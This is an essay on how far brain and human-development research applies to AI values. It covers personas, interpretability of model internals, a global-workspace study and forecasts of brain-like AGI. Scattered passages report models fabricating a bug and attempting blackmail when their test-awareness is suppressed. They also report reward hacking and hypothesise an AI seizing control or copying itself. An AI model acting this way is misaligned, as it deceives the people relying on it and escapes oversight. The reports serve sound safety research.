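Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, is more doubtful that a conversation has one definite character. He describes a language model as playing a range of characters at the same time. In a 2023 paper, he, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says they have thought of an object has normally chosen one, but a model may not have. If the user asks for the final answer several times from the same point, the model can name different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers.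 Values could be unsettled in the same way. Ten polite turns, for example, fit both a sincere assistant and a manipulative one, and the model might continue as either.

On Marks and colleagues' account of personas, the assistant character is the natural candidate for what has the values, since the same character appears in millions of conversations. Each of these views implies a different test of whether values are stable.

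| What might have the values | How long it lasts | What would show that its values are stable |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until developers retrain or replace the model | The same priorities whatever character the model plays |
| The instance | One conversation or task, or longer if notes carry over | The same priorities from start to finish |
| The persona | As long as models continue to portray it | The same priorities in every conversation in which it appears |

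The measurements so far best fit the view that values belong to the persona. Models that rarely gave harmful answers as the assistant often gave them when told to play a character who would, so their priorities changed with the character. The questionnaires are less decisive, because the characters that one model played became more alike as conversations went on. But the persona does not determine all of an instance's aims. If a buyer and a seller each use the same model to negotiate a price, two instances with the same persona will work against each other, much as two equally honest lawyers do. Predicting what they will do requires knowing both the persona's general values and the aims each instance gets from its context.

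### More stable than a person, and less independent

Fixed weights could make a model's values more stable than a person's. A single continuous life, which the objection treats as the source of human stability, also allows people's values to change. Someone who spends ten years in a corrupt office, for example, may gradually come to accept bribery. If a user persuades one instance of a model that bribery is acceptable, the weights do not change, and the next conversation starts from the same place. Fatigue and bitterness do not build up in the weights either.

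One drawback of starting afresh is that an instance that realises it has hurt someone cannot pass on the lesson. Developers can correct the model in later training, but that is their decision and not the instance's own response to blame. Memory features reduce this drawback, but they also reduce the benefit of starting afresh. If someone convinces an agent that a manager approves of bribes and the agent records this in its notes, later instances may act on it long after that conversation.

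Shared weights also make errors correlated. If 1,000 officials each have an independent 1% chance of accepting a bribe on any given day, about ten will accept on a typical day, and rarely more than 20. If 1,000 instances of one model instead all receive the same offer each day, and 1% of possible offers are worded in a way that persuades this model, then on most days none will accept, but about once in 100 days all 1,000 will. The average is still ten a day, so someone who knew only the average would badly underestimate the risk of many instances accepting at once.

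Correlated mistakes among instances of one model weaken the usual remedy of asking for a second opinion. If three people each miss 10% of fraudulent payments and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% will get past all three. Three instances with the same 10% miss rate and exactly the same blind spots will still miss the full 10%, however many times each payment is checked. Real instances fall somewhere between these extremes, because they have different contexts and sampling makes their outputs partly random.

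## Full access to networks, limited access to brains

Exact copying makes instances of a model prone to the same mistakes, but it also makes the model unusually easy to study. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 70B and read each of its roughly 70 billion weights. They can also record its activations as it runs. The main vector passed from layer to layer has 8,192 numbers, so recording it at all 80 layers gives about 655,000 numbers per token. They can then change one of those numbers, run the same text again and know that any difference in the output came from the change. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so only people it gives access to can do this with Claude.

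### What researchers can record from brains

Neuroscientists have to choose whether to map a brain's connections, record its activity, or do a little of both. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published in *Nature* in 2024, presents a connectome of an entire fruit fly brain, which is a map of its neurons and their connections. Researchers imaged thin slices of the brain with an electron microscope, traced the neurons by computer and corrected the tracing by hand. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, the map contains 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections above a minimum strength. It does not include the neurons' activity while the fly was alive.

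A 2025 project in mice both mapped the connections between neurons and recorded neurons' activity. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a reconstruction of more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses in about a cubic millimetre of tissue. A mouse brain is roughly 500 times larger, and a human brain more than a million times larger. Before imaging the tissue, the researchers recorded an estimated 75,909 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They made these recordings in 14 separate scans. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* gives a total of 115,372 recorded units, which counts some neurons twice, so the researchers recorded an average of at most about 8,200 neurons at a time.

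Other groups have recorded more neurons at once in less detail. In 2021, Jeffrey Demas, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues recorded about a million neurons in mouse cortex, between 1% and 2% of the neurons in the mouse's brain. They took roughly two images per second, and a neuron can fire many times between images. In people, electrodes inside the brain usually pick up hundreds of neurons at most, fewer than one in 100 million of the brain's neurons.

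| | Language model with public weights | Fruit fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections mapped | All, with exact strengths | The whole brain of one fly | About a cubic millimetre of one brain |
| Activity recorded in the mapped system | Every unit, for every token | None | About 76,000 neurons over 14 scans |
| Can researchers copy it and repeat a run exactly? | Yes | No | No |

Because nobody can copy a brain, it is also hard to know how far a map of one animal's brain applies to another's. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the fly map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Most strong connections appeared in both flies, but connection strength varied surprisingly. The most common cell type in a region needed for learning and memory was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other.

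### Study the network, or test the analogy?

One response to this difference is to stop reasoning from brains. Someone who wants to know whether a model will deceive its users can examine the model, whereas an argument based on the hypothalamus depends on an organ that nobody can record completely.

The opposite response is that full access makes analogies with the brain more useful, because researchers can test them. Researchers can't tell what to look for from a list of 70 billion weights alone, but a theory of the brain can guide them. If the theory predicts that a certain internal state causes a certain behaviour, they can alter the state and see what happens. Mineault and colleagues hope that the two fields will exchange methods, with neuroscientists also using techniques developed to study AI systems.

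Both responses recommend experiments on networks, but they differ on whether theories of the brain help researchers choose those experiments. A study published in July 2026 provides some evidence on this question.

### Predictions from global workspace theory

People can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brains control their breathing, an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, explains the difference. In this theory, many specialised brain processes work outside awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read.

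Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether Claude models had developed something similar. They took no position on whether the models have experiences. If a model has a workspace, a small set of its internal representations should have five properties:

1. The model can report them when asked.
2. It can bring them to mind, or keep them out, on instruction.
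3. It uses them for unspoken steps in its reasoning.
4. It can use the same representation for many different tasks.
5. It does not need them for routine processing.

These predictions could easily have failed, because in the brain the workspace seems to depend on recurrent loops that transformers lack.

To find candidates, the researchers started from the first property. They developed a method, the Jacobian lens, that estimates which words an activation inclines the model to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

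J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)]

Here h_(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ for token *t*, and the fraction measures how a small change to that activation would alter the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one, *t′*. E averages over tokens and 1,000 texts, because a change might make the model output "spider" in one text for reasons specific to that text. Multiplying a new activation by J_ℓ and converting the result into scores for each token gives a ranked list of words. Each word has its own direction in the activations, and the researchers call the small combinations of these directions the J-space.

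They could then swap one concept for another. Suppose an activation measures 5 along the "spider" direction and 1 along the "ant" direction. The swap sets these values to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

| Task | Concepts swapped | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport and name it | Soccer and rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider and ant | 8 | 6 |
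| Name the capital of France | France and China | Paris | Beijing |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish and French | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish and French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The last two rows support the fifth prediction particularly well, because the same swap changed what the model inferred about the passage's language but not the language it wrote in.

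To test the second prediction, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared near the top of the lens's list even though the model never wrote it. When told to ignore a concept, models represented it less than when told to focus on it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

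### How strong is the evidence for a workspace?

The swaps did not always work. Across 50 questions like the one about spiders, they produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the fourth prediction, swaps like the one between France and China worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest the model may represent some concepts in ways that no single token captures.

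They also checked whether the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8". If it did, swapping spider for ant should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping 8 for 6. The animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have identified the animal before computing the number of legs.

In another experiment, researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token. When they did this across many layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, but barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

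Anthropic invited several experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call swapping the contents of a workspace "a dream for neuroscientists". They think the theory proved remarkably useful for understanding language models. They also list ways the models differ from people, including that they lack continuous activity, a body and lasting memories of events.

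At their suggestion, Anthropic looked for ignition, the brain's sudden, all-or-nothing response when a faint stimulus reaches awareness. Its researchers gave the model a mixture of two countries' input vectors in place of a country's name. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

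Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that some representations are especially accessible to the model. They are not convinced that these form a single system with shared mechanisms, let alone one that connects separate specialised modules. The method might also have guaranteed part of the result. It selects directions that strongly affect the model's output, so we would expect many parts of the network to respond to them.

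Neel Nanda, who leads research on language model internals at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory, but considers the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting claim. His position is close to the view that researchers should simply study the network. Still, the theory led Gurnee and colleagues to test for selectivity and ignition, and both tests could have produced evidence against it.

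The study is better evidence for borrowing theories of reasoning than for borrowing theories of motivation, because shared intermediate results, such as the output of an edge detector, are useful whatever a system's goals are.

### Why access is not understanding

Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee an explanation of how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor, where they could check the answers because engineers know exactly how such a chip works. In one experiment, they removed transistors one at a time and tested whether the chip could still start each of three video games, including *Donkey Kong*. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist who reasoned about the chip as if it were a brain might conclude that some of these transistors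 were specialised for *Donkey Kong*, but they performed basic operations that the other games happened not to need in the same way. Jonas and Kording found real patterns in the data with these methods, but the patterns didn't reveal how the chip's processing was organised.

The same mistake is possible when researchers silence parts of a language model, as Xu and colleagues did with "value neurons". The swaps in the workspace study are harder to misread, because damage to a network often produces a wrong answer but rarely produces the specific answer that the swap should, such as the correct number of legs for an ant.

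In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but nobody can still reliably predict the worm's behaviour from the diagram alone. It does not show how strongly each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, and some chemical signals travel outside the mapped connections. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one by one and found that signals often spread differently from what the anatomy suggested.

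Anyone with a language model's weights can run them and reproduce its behaviour, but each run shows only how the model responds to one input. To predict how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried, researchers need a simpler description of what the weights do.

### Byrnes's four doubts

Byrnes doubts that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, can by itself make a future brain-like AGI safe. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he gives four reasons:

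- Some entries in the system's model of the world may resist description, like the thousands of unspoken habits that make a salesperson charming.
- Even if careful work can explain one entry, there will be millions.
- The system will keep learning, so its knowledge and desires will change after researchers have analysed them.
- If one company keeps pausing its AI to check it, a less careful competitor will overtake it.

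He supports interpretability as part of a plan and objects only to relying on it. Recent results address some of these doubts better than others.

Full access to a network lets researchers describe only some of what it computes. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how a Claude model added two numbers. One set of features estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit, although the model's own explanation described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Researchers can therefore sometimes describe a process that the model's explanation gets wrong. But addition is much easier to describe than a trait such as charm, and the Jacobian lens sometimes returns lists of words that nobody can interpret. The J-space also accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in a model's activations.

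Progress on the second doubt is more encouraging. The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and no separate investigation of each concept, so it can screen large numbers of transcripts. When Gurnee and colleagues reviewed a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and invented one, the lens returned "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug. They also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. This was a fairer check because the right answer was known, as it was for the microprocessor. For a model trained to write malicious code, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick".

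Nanda expects screening to raise false alarms and to miss some important reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space altogether, as continuing a Spanish passage does.

The third doubt hardly applies to a deployed language model with fixed weights. For a system that keeps learning, researchers would have to update their tools repeatedly. Nanda reports that ten short texts are enough to make a useful lens, so this tool would be easy to rebuild, but researchers would not learn from rebuilding it whether a new desire was dangerous.

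Monitoring that takes few resources also makes caution easier, since a company could read some of its AI's internal states while the AI continued to work. But a careless competitor could still choose not to use the method, whatever researchers learn about a model's internals, so Byrnes's fourth doubt is mainly a problem for regulation and agreements between companies.

Researchers have also begun to use interpretability to change what models do, as in the experiments with emotion vectors. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give an ethical reflection if someone interrupted its work and asked for one. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score when reporting on invented bugs still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The training therefore seems to have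 worked largely by changing what the model represented as it decided what to write.

Researchers used the same access to show that good behaviour can depend partly on recognising a test. In a blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. In most of the remaining trials it still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion was only part of the explanation. The researchers could not have separated suspicion from ethical objections by reading only the model's answers.

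### What human lives add

People are still a better source of evidence than language models about how motives develop over decades. The Dunedin Study has followed about 1,000 New Zealanders since their births in 1972 and 1973. In 2011, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported that participants who had more self-control as children tended to have better health, fewer money problems and fewer criminal convictions at age 32. Biographies and historical records also describe what people did after they gained power, lost a child or changed religion. No language model has been in use long enough to provide comparable evidence, and a model that developers replace after a year cannot provide it.

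Developers can record a network's development by saving its weights throughout training. They can then return to an earlier point and train it again with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a child. This would let them test ideas from human development. For example, they could measure how often copies of a partly trained model give up a small immediate reward for a larger later one, then train the copies further in different ways and see whether the early differences still predict how they behave.

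## Whether future AI systems will be more like brains

Most of the objection concerns current language models. If later systems share more with brains, findings about brains could apply to them better than to today's models. But a system can become more brain-like in some respects and not others, and only some of those respects affect its goals.

### Six properties of brains

A brain learns while it acts, plans with a learned model of the world, and changes its behaviour largely according to reward. It also has innate drives, a body and its own way of adjusting the connections between its neurons. The table compares leading language models in 2023 with those in late 2026. The 2026 figure for reinforcement learning is a guess that did not come from a laboratory. Byrnes (2026) repeats it in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

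| Property | 2023 | Source | Late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during deployment | No, the input only gets longer | The Transmitter | No, knowledge is fixed after training | Asterisk; Dehaene and Naccache |
| Planning with a learned world model | No, models predict the next word | McCoy and colleagues | In games and robotics, but not in how developers train language models | Asterisk |
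| Behaviour shaped mainly by reward | No, mostly by prediction | Pope | Disputed, with perhaps 20% of training computation going to reinforcement learning | Byrnes |
| Innate drives | None, since nothing is good or bad for the model | Chemero | None built in | Asterisk |
| A body | None | Chemero | None | Dehaene and Naccache |
| A brain-like learning rule | No, backpropagation | *The brain as a blueprint* | No, backpropagation | *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* |

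The sources on learning rules cover deep learning in general, and The Transmitter covers transformers in general, so neither describes the systems of a particular year. The clearest change since 2023 is in the use of reward. Agents can now keep notes between tasks, but writing a note doesn't change the model's weights.

### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a system that could invent a science or build a company by the same algorithmic methods that let people do so. *Foom & Doom 2* specifies that such a system need not simulate a brain in detail or have human drives. He expects it to use a form of reinforcement learning that plans with a learned model, more like MuZero than a language model, and to keep learning as it works.

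In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) infers, mainly from the human cortex, that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has yet discovered how it works. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar layers, and its design has to fit in a fairly small genome. People with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, although none of these resembles a task on the African savannah. Deaf children in Nicaragua also created a grammatical sign language without having one to copy, which Byrnes thinks a language model that had never encountered grammar could not do.

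Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022. He says it will "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, or between 2030 and 2050 counting from 2025. He points out that GPT-4 came only five years after the first large language models, but that hard problems can stay unsolved for decades. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* repeats the range and says the true figure could be lower or higher. The range mostly reflects uncertainty, and planning around either end would be a mistake.

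The cortex proves that the algorithm exists, but not that people will find it soon or that language models will fall short without it. Byrnes says he believes language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help, but he doesn't argue for this in the post.

Language models have since produced new mathematics, including work on the unit distance conjecture. Byrnes replied in 2026 that mathematicians could follow that work using concepts they already had. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned Go and chess by playing against itself, and within days it surpassed what people had learned about both games over centuries. Byrnes also admitted that he finds it hard to predict what the limitation he has in mind will prevent language models from doing, which makes his forecast hard to test before a new kind of system appears.

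### Marblestone on training signals

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, thinks AI researchers can still learn from the brain, mainly about what to train a system to do. In Asterisk, he divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He considers the first two largely mastered and the third "deeply underexplored". In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave different parts of the cortex their own highly specific training signals. A language model, by contrast, has only one training signal during pretraining.

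A 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues shows what such signals could do. An infant's brain might have a simple innate detector for one object setting another in motion. Hands are usually what moves the other object, so the infant can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can recognise hands and find faces can then learn where other people are looking. This helps the infant attend to the same things as its parents. In the model, one crude signal thus leads in stages to a social skill that the genome does not have to specify.

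Fruit flies provide some evidence that brains use many signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. These respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and outside cues, and send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He expects this research to require very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

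He cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not tell us how to steer a superintelligence. He also says that Byrnes's theory of the brain has little to offer AI safety if language models prove sufficient for general intelligence.

### Learning from experience

Other researchers want AI to acquire some of these properties without copying the brain closely. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data is running out as a source of progress. They expect agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For example, an agent helping someone get fitter might be rewarded according to the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. They suggest the user's satisfaction could guide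 which measurements count.

Such an agent would learn more like an animal does, but its rewards would still be unlike an animal's. A person who helps a friend get fit usually wants the friend to be well, while this agent would have learned to improve certain readings and keep the user satisfied. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, worries about goals of this kind. An AI that ruthlessly wanted people to be pleased in the short term would tell them what they wanted to hear, and one that wanted them pleased in the long term would have a reason to take control and change their minds.

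Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed a different approach in a 2022 paper. His system would predict the results of its possible actions and choose those with the lowest predicted cost. The designers would fix part of the cost, analogous to pain or hunger, and the system would learn the rest. Marblestone notes how much this overlaps with Byrnes's picture of the brain.

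V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun worked there, is a step in this direction. It learned from more than a million hours of video, and the researchers then trained a version of it on about 62 hours of robot recordings. To have a robot move an object, a person gives it a picture of the desired result. The model predicts the outcomes of various action sequences, and the robot takes the first step of the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. This is planning with a learned world model, but the person supplies the goal.

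### Continual learning

Learning during deployment is difficult for current networks because new training tends to overwrite what they learned earlier. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on new facts and measured how much its score fell on older questions. The score fell by 89% when they adjusted all the weights, and by 71% when they trained a small set of added weights, a method similar to the one used for Centaur. It fell by only 11% when they changed just the memory entries that the new facts activated unusually strongly.

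In the same year, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes about a passage and then trained it on them. They used reinforcement learning to favour notes that improved its later answers. Without access to the passage, the model answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it had been trained on the passage alone. It still forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones.

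Both methods help a model store information, but Byrnes means more than that by continual learning. In his view, people and scientific communities generate ideas, keep those that work, build on them without limit, and discard mistakes, as when a new textbook omits a disproved theory.

If AI systems did learn in this way, evidence about how human values change over a lifetime would become more relevant to them. Their values would also be harder to guarantee, because a system that had passed a safety test could later discover new options and new ways of thinking about its situation.

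### Why AI might stay unlike the brain

Many AI researchers expect that large language models won't need continual learning or a separate world model, because the models may already store enough knowledge and predict well enough without them. Byrnes estimates, from his own impression rather than a survey, that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

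The Transmitter gives a historical reason to expect AI and neuroscience to keep diverging. When John von Neumann described the design of modern computers in 1945, the only work he cited was a paper on how neurons might compute. Computer science then developed with little further help from neuroscience. Digital chips easily perform operations that would be difficult for neurons, so engineers have no particular reason to avoid them. Even the recurrent networks that researchers are now reconsidering, partly to save energy, often rely on such operations.

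This argument is stronger for architectures and learning rules than for reward. Engineers may never need neurons that communicate in spikes. But anyone who wants an agent to act over months has to decide what counts as success, though they could do so without studying the brain.

### How much reinforcement learning contributes

Byrnes thinks leading models are not moving towards the kind of system he has in mind, at least so far. They may be if reward is becoming the main influence on them, but he says that even if half of a model's training computation went to reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, this might supply only 0.01% of the information the model learns.

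The reasoning is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose a model writes an answer of 10,000 tokens and a program marks it right or wrong. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, the mark carries

−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits

of information. Text of the same length in pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. If each token supplied one bit, that would be 10,000 bits, or more than 11,000 times as much.

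Byrnes also points out that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable. Training that rewards only the final answer does little to keep the reasoning in ordinary language, so he would expect it to drift towards gibberish if reinforcement learning had transformed the model. A reader objected that a mathematician can have an insight without words and still write it up in familiar terms. A model's internal processing could similarly change a lot while its written reasoning stayed readable.

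A more serious difficulty, which also applies to Byrnes's figures for a hard proof, is that a stage's share of the bits does not measure its share of the influence on a model's goals. One reader noted that knowing which pastry a particular bakery is famous for requires information but has no bearing on alignment. Byrnes largely agreed but added that pretraining also supplies the beginnings of goals. For example, a pretrained model might continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, that continuation can become an action.

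Another reader asked why companies would use a fifth of their computation for reinforcement learning if it is so inefficient. One reason is that further pretraining brings diminishing returns. On one estimate from the discussion, ten times as much computation removes only about 11% of the remaining reducible prediction error. Reinforcement learning also concentrates on abilities that companies can sell. Suppose a pretrained model can perform every step of a 20-step task, but gets each one right only 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing the task is 1 in 10²⁰. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will finish 36% of the time.

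More reinforcement learning would not necessarily make models more brain-like either. *RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual set-up for language models is so simplified that it hardly needs the methods of reinforcement learning. In a maze, a learner has to discover how its actions change the world, but when a language model produces a token, the new situation is just the old text with that token added. Agents that browse websites or run programs do have to discover the consequences of their actions, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* suggests that training agents may give reinforcement learning a much larger role than its traditional one as the "cherry on top" of training that is mostly prediction.

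### Mixing imitation into a new kind of AI

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to lack the human-like inclinations that language models pick up by imitation. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that developers could add imitation to almost any kind of AI. Early versions of a brain-like system would probably be weak, so its developers would have good reason to train it on human text as well, or to combine it with a language model. The first AlphaGo similarly learned from human games before improving by playing against itself.

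Byrnes doubts that this would help the system learn. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?" and tries to work it out. A module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would interfere with that. The reader answered that developers would not have to use imitation so crudely, and that people also learn a lot from what others say and do. The reader's case seems stronger to me for early systems, since companies tend to use whatever improves results and have already paid for the text.

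It is less clear that the imitation would preserve kindness. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that its model of human play gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Search and training to win had led it away from what a person would do, which is why it was so strong. If a brain-like AGI began with human inclinations but learned for years from other rewards, its designers would need a reason to think it would not depart from human kindness in the same way.

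### Brain-like learning without human drives

If Byrnes's forecast came true, the objection would be much weaker for findings about learning. For instance, a system that learned from prediction errors as animals do should show blocking. Research on how people come to value new things would be a reasonable guide to how the system would come to value them. Much of shard theory would also apply more directly.

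Findings about kindness, however, may not apply to an AI that learns like a brain. According to Byrnes, people care about each other because of innate social rewards in the steering subsystem, and engineers could build the learning part of the brain without those rewards. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. An AI with a perfect copy of a mouse's cortex but no such circuits would have no reason to feel lonely. Its lack of social drives would be a critical disanalogy even though it learned in the same way as the mouse.

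Neuroscience could still help the designers, because they would choose the drives. Eliezer Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which could influence human behaviour only by selecting drives that then shaped what people learned. Byrnes thinks programmers would have more direct control than this comparison suggests, since they could write the reward function themselves, though he says nobody knows what to write.

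A mistake in the reward function could cause serious harm. One program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing, and a more capable system would find better loopholes. Even with a good reward function, the system would choose actions by its learned estimate of reward, which could be wrong about anything it had not yet tried. Experience would usually correct the estimate, but too late if the system had already edited its own reward function or sent out a copy of itself.

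### Designing a reward function for kindness

Byrnes proposes starting from two human social rewards. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes people feel good when those they admire think well of them, and over time it develops into pride in being a certain sort of person. He would leave out the rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights. He guesses that compassion and norm-following take the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code in the human genome.

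To install these rewards, designers would have to do three things:

- They would need to find or create representations of human emotions inside the AI and label them, so that the reward function could refer to them.
- They would have to make sure the AI used those representations when it thought about people, perhaps by making it rewarding to pay attention to faces and voices.
- The AI would need experience that triggered the rewards. Videos might be enough for sympathy, but approval requires people who respond to the AI itself.

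For the labelling, Byrnes currently leans towards having the AI learn about emotions by watching people and then using interpretability to find its representations of them. The emotion vectors in Claude suggest that this is possible for a language model. But nobody has a complete account of human emotions to check the labels against, and a system that keeps learning might change its representations after researchers have labelled them.

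Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful system, because the surest way to make everyone feel good might be to drug them. Byrnes hopes that pride in respecting people's wishes would prevent this. He reasons that very strong sympathy would lead to forced bliss and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. This doesn't quite follow, because there may be no such strength. Suppose that helping a stranger produces 1 unit of happiness and takes the AI 2 units of effort, while drugging everyone produces 100 units of happiness and reduces its pride by 150 units. The AI will help the stranger only if it weights happiness at more than 2, and will refuse to drug people only if the weight is below 1.5, so no weight achieves both. If drugging people reduced its pride by 500 units instead, any weight between 2 and 5 would work. Byrnes accepts that his argument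 isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right setting.

Byrnes also worries that the AI might care about the wrong things, ignoring some people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He worries too that pride depends on the possibility of being caught. Many people behave worse when nobody can hold them to account, and a superintelligence might never expect to be caught. Byrnes thinks some virtues can survive this, such as his own honesty. He is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, so he doubts that he is honest merely to win approval.

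Byrnes therefore prefers virtues that grow out of something the system already enjoys. A person who hates being confused may come to admire others who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being clear and honest too. An AI that only sought a particular person's approval would be more likely to learn to seem honest, because how it comes across immediately affects that person's reaction. Byrnes isn't sure how enjoyment leads to pride in people, or whether an AI would need emotions of its own for the same thing to happen.

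*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble human ones to be safe, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. An AI that reliably refused to deceive people would pass this test even if its reasons were alien to us. The essay acknowledges that this doesn't solve the familiar problem of an AI with long-term goals finding a harmful plan that its rules happen not to forbid.
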